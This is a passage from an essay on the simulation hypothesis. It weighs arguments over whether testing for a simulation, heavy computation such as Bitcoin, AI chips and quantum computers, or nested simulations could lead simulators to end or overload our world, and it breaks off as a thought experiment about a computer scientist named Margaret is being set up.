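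The calculation also changes if refusing to test carries its own risk of termination. Suppose some simulators want to see us investigate, and let r be the chance, if we are simulated, that they end a world that declines to. With B at zero, testing beats not testing by

s [d (K − tL) + rL]

With the numbers above, d (K − tL) is −9.99, so an r of about one in 100,000 is enough to cancel it. If r is twice that, rL is 20 and testing comes out ahead by about 2. Such a small r is enough because a test creates the danger of discovery only in the one case in a hundred where it detects something, whereas the simulators could always see that we had refused. If only an actual discovery would satisfy them, a test would also help only one time in a hundred, and r would have to be almost as large as t, about one in 1,000.

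### How much would be lost

Greene assumes that most people would consider the harm of our world ending many times greater than the benefit of learning whether it is simulated. If the harm were smaller relative to the benefit than Greene assumes, testers could accept a larger chance of termination.

One reason for a smaller L is that a simulated world may not have long to run anyway. Turchin and colleagues argue that nearly all of the most likely kinds of simulation end within hundreds of years or less, partly because short simulations require less computation and partly because simulators have no reason to continue once they have their answer. If a discovery led to a shutdown, we would then lose the remaining decades or centuries, not the far longer future that a civilization in base reality might have. Billions of lives would still be cut short.

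Saad observes that our world will end somehow even without termination, so some last generation will have its lives and projects cut short in any case. From an impartial standpoint, it is not clear why this would be worse for us than for later people, who might be more numerous and live better lives. This weakens one reason for dreading termination, but Saad also notes that termination might destroy immense future value.

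An anonymous referee of Greene's paper suggested that ending a simulation might be less bad than destroying an unsimulated world, because conscious life would continue outside the simulation and people very like us might live on in parallel runs. Greene replies that the same may be true in base reality. Many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite and therefore contains beings just like us, yet few people conclude that destroying the Earth would hardly matter.

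*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) offers the most radical way to shrink L. It defends the view that what you should expect to experience next depends on which world best explains your present state according to a universal method of induction. On this view, whether a particular computer keeps running is almost irrelevant. If somebody switches off an isolated simulation with an inhabitant called Charlie, the pattern in the computer's memory disappears, but the probabilities of what Charlie will experience next hardly change. A closed simulation is therefore more like a movie than a zoo, because destroying a copy of a movie does not affect its characters.

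If this is right, L is close to zero and Greene's argument fails. But the view depends on a large and contested claim about what a person's future consists of. Even someone 90% confident in the view would have to keep a tenth of L, which in the example raises the break-even value of t only from one in a million to one in 100,000.

K could also be larger than the satisfaction of knowing, if simulators rewarded a civilization for finding them. Greene accepts that such a reward could in principle justify a test, but as far as he knew in 2018, nobody had seriously defended a test for that reason. He likened the hope of being moved to a paradise after termination to speculative theology.

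### Simulators who want to see a discovery

Saad cites two replies to Greene. The longer one is a 2022 paper by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham, who offer a series of positions, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

The argument begins with the possibility that our simulators are themselves simulated. If there are only two levels, base reality and ours, our simulators must live in base reality. With three levels, and an equal chance that we are on either of the simulated ones, the chance that they live in base reality is 1/2. With n levels it is 1/(n − 1), so with eleven levels it is only 10%. Simulators who suspected they were simulated would want to know what happens to a civilization that finds out it is simulated. They might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to make the discovery, in which case refusing to test would be the dangerous choice.

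Counting levels is a poor guide, because some levels may contain far more worlds than others. If base reality contains 1,000 simulations and only ten of those run one simulation each, then 1,000 of the 1,010 simulated worlds (about 99%) have simulators in base reality. But Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's argument doesn't depend on the count. Even rational simulators in base reality could not be certain that they were not simulated, so they too would have some interest in how simulated people react to learning the truth about their world.

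This makes Greene's exception look less unusual, and some simulators may well run worlds to watch their inhabitants discover the simulation. However, a general interest in discoveries would not protect a simulation that had another purpose. A historian fascinated by the sociology of religion might still discard a simulation of trade policy if a new religion had upset the results. The risk depends on how many simulations exist to study discovery, or could switch to that purpose, compared with how many a discovery would spoil. Nobody has a good estimate of either number.

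### Whether anyone would behave differently

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next argue that a discovery would barely affect the events that simulators are likely to study. Greene himself accepts that most ordinary beliefs would remain true. People who learned that they were simulated would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. Climate scientists would have no reason to stop studying the climate, and an aspiring social worker would have no reason to become a physicist. At most, some fundamental physicists would change topics.

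Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that people might not feel less free if they learned that somebody had created their world. They suggest that perhaps most people already believe that an agent created the world, and that for some of them this belief supports their sense of being free. One of them also has early data suggesting that theories about other agents controlling the world have very little effect on people's sense of free will, though both philosophers put little weight on these data.

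Hanson argued in a 2001 essay that if you might be simulated, then other things being equal you should care less about the future and about other people, try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy. If even a small fraction of humanity took this advice seriously after a confirmed discovery, politics and saving could change noticeably. Bostrom finds Hanson's considerations weak and partly outweighed by others. He recommends roughly the same conduct whether or not we are simulated, including brushing your teeth and being kind to other people and animals. His advice may be wiser, but researchers would have to worry about what people would actually do.

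The timing of the discovery also matters. A study of what caused the First World War would not need data from the 2020s, and if simulators stop a run once they have their answer, such a run would have ended long ago. So if we are in a research simulation, it presumably concerns our own period or a later one. Turchin and colleagues think the most likely subjects are global catastrophes and the arrival of superintelligence. It is far from obvious that an odd pattern in cosmic rays would spoil a study of either, although it might if it changed which technologies people feared or funded.

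### A mistaken discovery in base reality

A discovery might change history a great deal, but Braddon-Mitchell and Latham point out that much the same could happen in base reality by mistake. A theoretical error, a faulty instrument or a quantum fluke could give a laboratory there convincing but false evidence that its world was simulated. Its society would then react as ours would to a true discovery. By watching us, researchers could learn what such a mistake would do in their own world.

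They add that to study what would have followed from an event that never occurred, researchers have to make it occur in the simulation somehow, which requires some small departure from actual history. A successful simulation test would be one such departure. It should not bother researchers who want to know what follows from the event it produces, as long as the laws governing everything afterwards stay the same.

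This reply extends Greene's exemption for philosophy. If simulators can tolerate people who are convinced of the simulation hypothesis by an argument, because people in base reality could be convinced the same way, they should also tolerate people convinced by an instrument reading that could occur by accident in base reality. But the simulated and base-reality histories may soon differ, because other laboratories would try to repeat the result. A fluke would usually disappear, while a real flaw in the simulation would show up every time. A base-reality civilization could stay mistaken for centuries, but that would be unusual, so simulators who wanted typical histories would still have some reason to end the run.

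### Precaution in both directions

Greene's defenders might argue that even if simulators might not end a world over a discovery, we shouldn't take the chance that they would. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham answer that a strong precautionary principle, on which we should avoid anything that might lead to catastrophe, gives no guidance here. Simulators might end our world because we tested or because we didn't, so the principle rules out both testing and not testing.

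That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the mere possibility of disaster, but Greene relies on expected value, which depends on how likely each danger is. In the terms used above, we have to compare r with d × t if any test would please the curious simulators, or with t if only a discovery would.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude that people should run a suitable experiment if anyone develops one. When only a discovery would do, this conclusion requires that t exceed r by no more than K/L, which is one in a million in the worked example. Someone with no idea which danger is larger might treat them as equal, and then the value of knowing would favour the test. But there is some reason to think they are unequal. Greene's simulators would be acting like researchers, who already discard spoiled runs. Simulators who study whether civilizations discover the truth would have less reason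 to discard the failures, because they would need to count them.

### The objection that every civilization gets this far

The other reply that Saad cites is a blog post, *Don't Fear The Simulators* by Scott Alexander (2019; not the Alexander who reinterpreted IBM's memory errors). It answers Greene's newspaper essay by considering how capable the simulators would have to be. Anyone who can simulate billions of conscious beings has almost free labour, so Alexander expects the simulators to have a monitor that follows and understands everything in our world. Such a monitor "probably reads the New York Times", and would know about the proposed tests years in advance. It could correct the flaw or make the instruments report false data. He argues that Greene's scenario requires simulators who notice our discovery at once but can't act on a warning in a major newspaper.

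Scott Alexander also doubts that we would be the first to raise the problem. A civilization that runs simulations would presumably run thousands or millions of them, and the inhabitants of many would eventually test the sky for anomalies. If a flaw in the program revealed that all of these worlds were simulated, the simulators would have met the problem before and built in a remedy. Every civilization probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated, including the unsimulated one that the simulators want to study, so they could not panic each time a simulated civilization did the same.

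The last point is right about asking the question and probably about running the tests, but it doesn't cover a positive result. An unsimulated civilization would presumably ask the question too, build its telescopes and find nothing, so a simulated world would start to differ from it only when a test succeeded.

The argument that simulators would falsify the data mostly reduces d, the chance of detection. That lowers the stakes of a test, but it cannot make a negative expected value positive while B is zero. More importantly, if simulators who mind discovery usually prevent it, then a world in which a discovery happens probably belongs to simulators who don't mind. Imagine 1,000 simulations, half of them run by simulators who mind. Suppose those simulators leave a detectable flaw in 1% of their worlds, and the others leave one in 10%. Then 55 worlds contain a flaw, and simulators who mind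 run 5 of them. If we found such a flaw, the chance that our simulators minded would be 5 in 55, or about 9%, rather than 50%. These figures are invented, but t should fall whenever the simulators who mind are also better at hiding.

A commenter under the post, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them, described a less attentive kind of simulator. Such simulators would not follow our news. They might look at nothing until the runs were over, or use a few automatic checks to catch runs that had obviously gone wrong. Greene could best escape Scott Alexander's dilemma by appealing to those checks. A program that needed little computing power could compare each run with the expected course of history and stop any that strayed too far, without having to interpret physics papers. But it would respond to a discovery only if the discovery had large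 visible effects, which Braddon-Mitchell and Latham doubt.

### Which premises survive

Greene's claim that a null result has almost no value holds for any test with no other scientific purpose. His claim that termination would do far more harm than the knowledge would do good also holds, unless something like algorithmic idealism is true. His claim that research simulations would be common is a reasonable guess, but so is Hanson's about entertainment. His argument is weakest in going from discovery to termination. A discovery would spoil only some kinds of study, the simulators most likely to object are also the most likely to have prevented it, and simulators who did not prevent it might find the result interesting.

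However, a test may not be worth running even if each step from discovery to shutdown is unlikely. Suppose we make the discovery, and there is a 20% chance that our world is a research simulation of the kind Greene describes. Suppose also that in such a simulation the discovery has a 10% chance of spoiling the data, and that the researchers have a 10% chance of ending a spoiled run instead of keeping or repairing it. Then t is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002, which is twice the value in the worked example and 2,000 times the break-even value. The test would break even if all three chances were about 1%.

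For this reason, the possibility that simulators want us to find out matters more than the other objections. Those make termination after a discovery less likely, while this one adds a danger in not testing. If that danger is even slightly larger than the one Greene describes, testing is the safer choice, but we have far too little evidence about simulators' motives to know which is larger.

Waiting may help avoid choosing too early. Saad recommends it to people in a different position, who might want to trigger a shutdown because they expect the future to contain more bad than good. He argues that delay keeps their other options open and gives them time to learn whether they are right. The same reasoning applies more easily to a simulation test. The truth about our world will still be there to discover in a century, so unless the simulators are impatient, people who wait lose only the benefit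 of knowing sooner.

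## Whether expensive experiments and computations could overload a simulation

Even simulators who don't care whether we discover them might object to how much computing power we use. Turchin and colleagues list ten ways in which a simulation could end and consider overload the most probable, because every simulation runs on a computer with limited resources.

Whether our activities add to the load depends on how the simulation works. If the program computes every particle at every moment, a data centre takes no more work than a pile of rock with the same number of particles. Our behaviour changes the load only if the simulators save computation by leaving things out. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on how large a computer our world would need, gives the example of sending space probes to the far reaches of the universe. This might strain a simulation that leaves things out, but it would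 make little difference to one that already computes everything.

### What a program can leave out

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* describes how simulators could save computation by rendering detail only when it is needed. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. They could store distant stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, because people observe only a few of their properties. Inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but only at the scale of everyday objects. Detail seen under a microscope would only have to look right, since the viewer usually can't compare it with the rest of the microscopic world.

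A program that generates only what astronomers see needs far less computation than one that simulates every atom. A large galaxy contains something like 10⁶⁸ atoms, while a picture of it 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high takes about 160,000 bits. If astronomers build a better telescope, the program has to add detail that agrees with the earlier picture, so it must store what it has already shown, but it still never has to compute the atoms.

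Bostrom also noted an exception for systems, such as computers, that people deliberately build to use unobserved microscopic events to produce results they can check independently. Nobody watches the electrons in a chip, but if the chip multiplies two numbers, somebody can repeat the multiplication on another machine or on paper and compare the answers.

### Answers that somebody checks

The simulators would still not have to simulate the electrons. They could find out what calculation the chip is supposed to perform, do it on their own hardware and insert the answer. Programmers who recreate old games consoles face the same choice. According to *Simulation Inferences*, a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 1972 arcade game Pong runs at ten frames a second at most on a 3,000-megahertz processor. An early program that imitated the behaviour of the much more complicated Nintendo Entertainment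 System, rather than its circuits, ran on a 25-megahertz processor, with some inaccuracies.

Simulators could sometimes skip even much of the calculation. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and a program called Hashlife can leap far ahead in it by storing recurring patterns and reusing the results. *Simulation Inferences* doubts that such tricks would always work and cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for determining what arbitrary programs will do. But that theorem concerns what can be computed at all, not how many steps it takes, so it doesn't by itself show that simulators would have to do all our work. The time hierarchy theorem is more relevant because it shows that some problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps can't be solved much faster by any program. No shortcut therefore works for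 every problem, although any particular calculation may have one.

Simulators could also use little computing power to fake a calculation that seems to need a lot. *Simulation Inferences* suggests wasting their computing power by testing one number after another against the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the simulators can skip the search and report that it found no exception. They would have to compute results only for the few numbers that somebody looked at individually.

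Bitcoin, the example Turchin and colleagues use, is harder to fake. Miners feed a batch of transactions and a trial number into a cryptographic hash function, which produces a seemingly random output. A miner wins if the output falls below a target. The only known way to find a winning number on an ordinary computer is trial and error, but anyone can check one almost instantly. The simulators could skip simulating the mining hardware, but they would still have to supply winning numbers, and finding one would take them as many attempts on average as it takes us. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the network's work in 2019 was roughly equivalent to 10²³ floating-point operations a second, though mining machines don't do floating-point arithmetic.

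A shortcut may exist here too. The hash function could have a weakness that nobody on Earth has found, or the search could run on a quantum computer, which can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps. A search that takes us 10²² attempts would then take about 10¹¹ steps.

Large AI systems pose a similar problem. Very capable simulators could write a convincing chatbot reply without running the chatbot's model. But researchers who have a copy of the model can rerun it with the same settings and compare the outputs digit by digit, so a fake would have to match the real calculation exactly. Simulators who ran thousands of histories could reuse some of the computation. If the histories were identical until 2025, for example, the simulators would need to compute every model trained before then only once.

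Particle collisions are more dramatic but would probably take less computing power to fake. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for a collision's outcome, so the program could draw each result at random from the right distribution, as physicists' simulation software does. For the Large Hadron Collider, the program would also need such fine detail only inside a ring 27 kilometres long.

### Today's load and a planet's

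Bostrom's 2003 paper cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Its low estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, is scaled up from the computation needed to reproduce a well-understood piece of the retina. Its high estimate, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.

These figures also give the cost of simulating human history, if brains account for most of it. About 100 billion people have lived. If they lived 50 years on average, or about 1.6 billion seconds, the total is

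10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) ≈ 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations

Bostrom's own range is ten times lower, at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The difference hardly matters, because the planet-sized computer could do even 10³⁷ operations in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

Our own computing is far smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates in its 2026 analysis *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so all the chips together could perform about 4 × 10²² operations a second at full speed.

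| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| World's AI chips, one second | 4 × 10²² |
| Bitcoin network in 2019, one second | 10²³ |
| Brains of 8 billion people, one second | 8 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁶ |
| World's AI chips, one year | 10³⁰ |
| All human brains in history | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ |
| Planet-sized computer, one second | 10⁴² |

The comparison is rough because the kinds of operation differ, but the gaps are much larger than any likely correction. The planet-sized computer could do the work all our AI chips do in a year in about a trillionth of a second, so today's load is negligible for simulators with that much power.

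The load from our computers is less negligible if the simulators set aside only enough computing power to simulate the people. On the low estimate of how many operations a brain performs, our AI chips already perform about 5% as many as 8 billion brains, and Bitcoin performed about 12% as many in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the chips would overtake the low estimate for brains in under three years and the high estimate in about nine.

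Even so, I doubt that this growth would surprise the people running an ancestor simulation.

The simulators would have had data centres in their own history too, so they would have planned for them. A simulation of an earlier period would presumably have ended before anyone built one. The risk of a shutdown begins when a civilization needs more computing power than its simulators planned to supply.

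A civilization that turned planets into computers could overload a simulation. A planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate between about 100,000 and 100 million complete human histories every second. If base reality has the same physics as our world, the simulators would need roughly one planet-sized computer for each of ours, and more if ours ran simulations with rendering tricks that the simulators could not exploit. We are a long way from this point. Even if AI chips kept tripling, they would take about 41 years to reach that speed, and we would run out of energy first. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit). At one erasure per operation, a planet-sized computer would need about 16,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

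Excessive demand would not necessarily end the world, because the simulators could let the program run more slowly. As Aaronson pointed out about the sign problem, the inhabitants wouldn't notice. But slowing down does not help if the program runs out of memory. *Simulation Inferences* raises the possibility that a simulation might have something like the Linux "OOM killer", which shuts down programs when memory runs short. Bostrom expects simulators to prevent excessive computing or to end a simulation soon after it begins, though he adds that they could end the simulation without ending the individuals in it.

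*Simulation Inferences* also argues that the more computing we do without disaster, the more confident we should be that we are not simulated, because simulating us would take an ever larger computer. So far this evidence is weak, since our survival rules out simulators with very little computing power but is almost no evidence against those with a planet-sized computer.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers could strain a simulation long before anyone converted a planet into a computer. Each added qubit, the two-state unit they are built from, doubles the work for simulators who track the machine's whole state on a classical computer. In October 2025, Google reported that its Willow chip had run a calculation 13,000 times faster than the best known classical method could on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Another quantum computer of similar quality could check the result,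 so simulators would find it harder to fake than a random-looking output that nobody can verify.

The largest version of that experiment used 65 qubits, which take 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, numbers to describe. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could update all of them more than 10²² times a second. At 140 qubits, a single update would take it more than a second. At about 150, the description would fill 10⁴⁷ bits, which is one estimate of how much memory a realistic Jupiter-sized computer would have. A classical simulator that stored and updated every number could therefore run short of memory or speed when simulating a machine that fits in a laboratory.

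But simulators only need the answers, and they may have easier ways to get them. Quantum computers make errors, which classical programs can exploit to simulate them with less computation. Some answers are also easy to get without a quantum computer. Suppose a future quantum computer finds the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number of the kind that protects internet traffic. Classical methods need something like 10³⁴ steps for this, which the planet-sized computer could perform in about ten nanoseconds. If somebody in our world made the number by multiplying two primes, the simulators might look up the primes in their records.

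Bostrom points out that the simulators may have quantum computers themselves. They could then represent each of our qubits with one of theirs, plus some overhead, and our quantum computers would be no more of a burden than our ordinary ones. Quantum computing therefore risks overloading a simulation mainly if the simulators have only classical computers and no shortcut for the particular problem we solve.

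### How much a faithful simulation would need

All these estimates assume that simulators leave most of the physics out. The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated what they would need if they left out much less. He began with the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a region of radius R that contains energy E, the maximum number of bits is

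I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then used Landauer's limit to find the energy needed to write that many bits, generously assuming a computer as cold as the cosmic microwave background, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

The bound for the visible universe is 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits. Writing that many bits would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe, so a universe like ours could not store even the starting state of a full copy of itself.

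For the Earth alone, the bound is 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits, about 10²⁸ times the memory of the Jupiter-sized computer. To write that many bits, the simulators would have to convert an entire globular cluster, a dense ball of stars with more than 100,000 times the Sun's mass, into energy. They would then need about as much energy again at every time step.

This second figure is probably far too high even for a faithful simulation. The Bekenstein bound is the most information a region could hold, and the Earth is far below that limit. It has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, each with about ten bits by ordinary thermodynamics, which makes about 10⁵¹ bits in all. Vazza accepts that describing a system's evolution may take fewer bits than the bound allows. In earlier work, he described the statistical evolution of the largest structures in the universe with a few times 10¹⁶ bits. But he thinks it implausible that an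 error-free simulation could reduce his totals by several orders of magnitude.

In Vazza's third case, the simulation includes only the detail that experiments require. He assumes the program must resolve the shortest wavelength observed. Cosmic rays have the shortest wavelengths, but they break up in the atmosphere, so the program does not need to resolve them inside the planet. Neutrinos can pass through the entire Earth, so they set the limit there. The most energetic one detected had an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza estimates that simulating the Earth at that resolution takes 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. The Sun emits enough energy to write them in about two minutes, and he grants that an advanced civilization might manage it.

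Running the simulation is much harder than starting it. Light crosses one neutrino wavelength in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the program needs more than 10³¹ steps for each simulated second. The fastest computer that Vazza considers is a tiny black hole, which could perform at most about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. At that speed, each simulated second would take about 4 × 10¹³ seconds, or 1.3 million years. (The paper gives 14 million years, apparently because of a unit conversion error.) With a cooler black hole, each simulated second would take about 100 million years.

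Vazza calls this "entirely implausible for any purpose", which is a weaker claim than physical impossibility. Five thousand years of history would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ years to run, more than ten million times the present age of the universe, but the people inside would not notice the delay. He also considers a program with time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. Each simulated second would then take minutes or hours to run.

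### Replies to Vazza

Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because the simulation argument never required a comprehensive simulation. He adds that base reality might have different physics and far more powerful computers. But even simulators able to run comprehensive simulations could run many more simplified ones with the same resources, so we would more likely be in a simplified one.

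Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar argument in a published commentary on Vazza's paper. In their own account of the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that simulators have to reproduce experiences, and that physics has to be consistent only where somebody investigates it. On this view, the neutrino argument fails because no one observes the neutrino inside the Earth. The program could calculate the chance that the neutrino gets through and then produce the right flashes of light in the detector.

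Vazza anticipated part of this reply. In the journal version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, he concedes that his limits don't apply to a simulation of a single mind. But he argues that many minds can compare their experiences, so the program needs a consistent model of the world, and that once they do physics experiments this "quickly escalates" into the planet-sized problem. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this escalation without demonstrating it. They are right that consistency among observers does not require computing everything between them. But they don't show how to guarantee consistency with little computation, and the earlier examples of hashing and quantum computing suggest that it sometimes takes a lot.

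They also cite research by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimate that human behaviour and perception process only about ten bits a second. This doesn't show that simulating a person takes little computation. A chess player may do a great deal of computation to choose a move that takes only a few bits to write down, and Bostrom's estimates for the brain are at least 10¹⁴ operations a second.

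In an April post, Vazza (2026) stood by his conclusions and said, fairly, that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. He also sampled a million imaginary universes with random physical constants. Some could run the neutrino-resolution simulation of Earth in real time on a reasonable power supply, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude.

If Vazza were right about every simulation that many people share, simulators with our physics could not be running our world. Any shutdown risk would then come from simulators with different physics, whose computing resources we could not estimate from the limits of our own computers. Aaronson argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that a computer inside a universe can simulate only something smaller than that universe. If our universe is as large as it looks, any simulators would therefore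 live in a larger one and would not be our descendants. They might find even our planet-sized computers trivial to simulate.

If Bostrom, Edge and Brown are right, simulators with our physics remain possible, and they could still face overload. The shortcuts that make such a simulation feasible also make the computing power it needs depend on what its inhabitants do, so the demand could rise sharply as we build more data centres. A brute-force simulation, if one is possible at all, would be largely unaffected by them.

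### Whether undecidability rules out any simulation

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no computer of any size could simulate the universe, which would remove the risk altogether. They suppose that the final theory of physics is a finite set of axioms from which a computer could derive space, time and everything else. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, then by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem some true statements in the theory's language cannot be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Since no algorithm can derive those facts, they conclude that nature must contain a non-algorithmic ingredient, which every simulation would lack.

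Some problems in physics are known to be undecidable. One is whether a quantum material has an energy gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to excite it. No algorithm can answer this for every material. However, that result concerns idealized materials of infinite size, and a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite piece to whatever precision an experiment could reach.

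Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, identifies a more basic problem, which is that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about where they lead. In the Game of Life, for example, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but any computer can calculate each step from the one before. Redden argues that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Such a process would perform hypercomputation, meaning computation that no ordinary computer can do, and nobody has found one.

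One proposed route to hypercomputation uses curved spacetime. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer could run for an infinite time while an observer waited for only a finite time, and the observer could then learn whether a program ever stops. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) finds that quantum effects block such schemes. Even in flat space, an observer can gain time on a computer by accelerating, as the travelling twin does in the twin paradox. But acceleration also exposes the observer to heat, and the speed-up available in a given time depends on how much heat they can survive. The result doesn't cover every form of hypercomputation, but it weakens one of the better-developed proposals.

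Redden's objection seems decisive against the argument as Faizal and colleagues state it. If nature were nevertheless uncomputable, as they claim, ordinary computers could not run a faithful copy of our world. An on-demand simulation might still be possible, since it would only have to reproduce the finite observations people make. Aaronson adds that a larger universe with uncomputable physics could simulate ours. The risk would disappear only if no simulation of any kind could produce our experiences, and undecidability does not establish that.

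## Running simulations inside a simulation

Greene argues that running ancestor simulations could be the most dangerous use of a large computer. The people in them may start simulations of their own, whose inhabitants may do the same, and the computers in base reality have to do the work for every level. By contrast, a huge computer that proves theorems, or even one that simulates billions of people in a state of euphoria, needs a limited and in principle predictable amount of computing. Greene is answering the objection that if starting simulations is risky because it uses up the simulators' computing power, then every advanced technology is risky too, as are population growth and the exploration of other planets. Greene grants that these may carry some risk.

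### The hanging problem

Greene asks readers to imagine using their computer to simulate themselves working at it. The simulated computer would run the same simulation, which would contain another simulated computer, and so on. The program would therefore never finish. He calls this the hanging problem.

Suppose one history takes one unit of computing, leaving out any simulations its inhabitants run, and each history contains m simulations of further histories. If the simulators let every history finish, the total cost C of the first one satisfies

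C = 1 + mC

If half of all simulated civilizations run one simulation and the rest run none, the average number per civilization, m, is one half. The total computing required, C, is then 2 times what a single simulation needs without nesting. If m is 1 or more, no finite amount of computing is enough. Limiting the depth of nesting makes C finite, but it can still be enormous. With 1,000 simulations per history and two nested levels allowed, C is about a million.

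The infinite loop is avoidable in principle. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer could calculate the future state of the universe, including its own state, in finite time. He assumes that the universe follows computable laws and that the computer can add memory as needed. But the computer always finishes later than the moment it is simulating. One of his examples resembles a diarist who writes a complete record of an earlier day, including the diary's own contents that day. Each entry is finite, but the diary keeps growing and never catches up with the present.

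According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert's mathematics also allows infinite chains of simulations in which the deeper levels are no less powerful than the ones above. This result assumes computers with unlimited time and memory. Simulators with finite machines have to divide their computing resources. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) calculates that if each civilization splits its simulation budget among 1,000 worlds, each simulation two levels below base reality gets less than a millionth of the original budget.

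A simulated computer also has finite hardware, so it never needs more computation from its host than its own circuits could perform, whether it is proving theorems or running fifty levels of worlds. The simulators therefore have less reason to worry about an endless loop than about the other simulations they have to give up. On the estimates in the previous section, all the human brains in history performed at most about 10³⁷ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If the inhabitants of one simulation ran such a computer for a century, it would perform about 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. With the same amount of computing, the simulators could run some 300 trillion human histories that stopped before anyone switched on such a computer.

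### Ending the world or limiting it

Greene thinks termination is the most straightforward remedy, since programmers already stop programs that loop endlessly or run out of memory. The simulators could end each simulation just before its inhabitants start their own, or after a fixed number of nested levels. If we would write such a rule into our simulations, we have some reason to think our simulators wrote one into ours, and we could not tell whether we were already on the last permitted level. A 2006 paper by Jenkins, which Thomas (2021) quotes in *Simulation Expectation*, concluded that simulations will probably end around the time the technology to create them becomes widely available, so planning beyond that date is futile.

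The simulators could instead change the simulated laws of physics so that simulation computers don't work, or change people's psychology so that nobody wants to build one. But such edits would spoil a research simulation, just as they would after a discovery. Greene calls this the relevance problem.

Bostrom thinks that if simulators limit or end civilizations that compute too much, most civilizations may be "leaf nodes" of the tree of simulations, meaning simulated civilizations that never run genuine simulations of their own. Rather than break our computers or end our world to prevent genuine simulations, the simulators could let us build a simulation computer and then supply plausible results without simulating anyone. A historian who requested 1,000 simulated versions of the First World War could not independently check most of the results, and simulators who had already run similar histories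 could reuse their records. This would largely avoid the relevance problem, because our history would continue much as if the simulations had worked.

Bostrom's version also has a different trigger. Greene singles out simulations, but a planet-sized computer that proved theorems for a century would perform the same 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Simulators who only wanted to save computing would have little reason to treat the two differently, unless theorems were easier to fake. A special rule against nested simulations makes more sense as a precaution by simulators who expect simulated civilizations to use most of their computing for simulations.

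Whether simulators impose some check also affects how likely we are to be simulated in the first place. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, point out that the cost of simulating a person includes the cost of that person's surroundings, and that the surroundings may include computers. Let G be the number of brains that a civilization can simulate for each of its own members, and let e be the efficiency of its simulations, meaning the fraction of the physical operations that do useful simulated work. If only brains needed computing, there would be eG simulated people for each person on the level above. But if the simulated civilization runs simulations as eagerly as its simulators do, each simulated person needs computing for at least G further brains. The ratio of simulated people to people on the level above is then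 at most

eG / (1 + G)

which is always less than e. With G at a million and e at one half, the ratio falls from 500,000 to just under one half. Each level then has fewer than half as many people as the one above, and most people live in base reality.

So unrestricted nesting would undermine the premise behind the simulation hypothesis, that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people. That premise can hold only if most simulations stop before their inhabitants run many of their own, or if something limits or fakes the ones they run. Anyone who thinks we are probably simulated because simulations take few resources should therefore expect our world to be subject to one of these checks, though not necessarily termination.

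### Margaret's program

Deciding to start a simulation may also be evidence about whether we are in one ourselves. Greene explores this with an imaginary computer scientist, Margaret, who is writing a program that will simulate her own past life millions of times with different starting conditions and chance events. The simulations take a few seconds to run, and nobody inside can tell that they are simulated. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. The other simulated Margarets live out a natural lifespan.

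Margaret finishes the program and has to decide whether to use it. She would find the results immensely rewarding, but if she is already in one of these simulations, running the program will kill her. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

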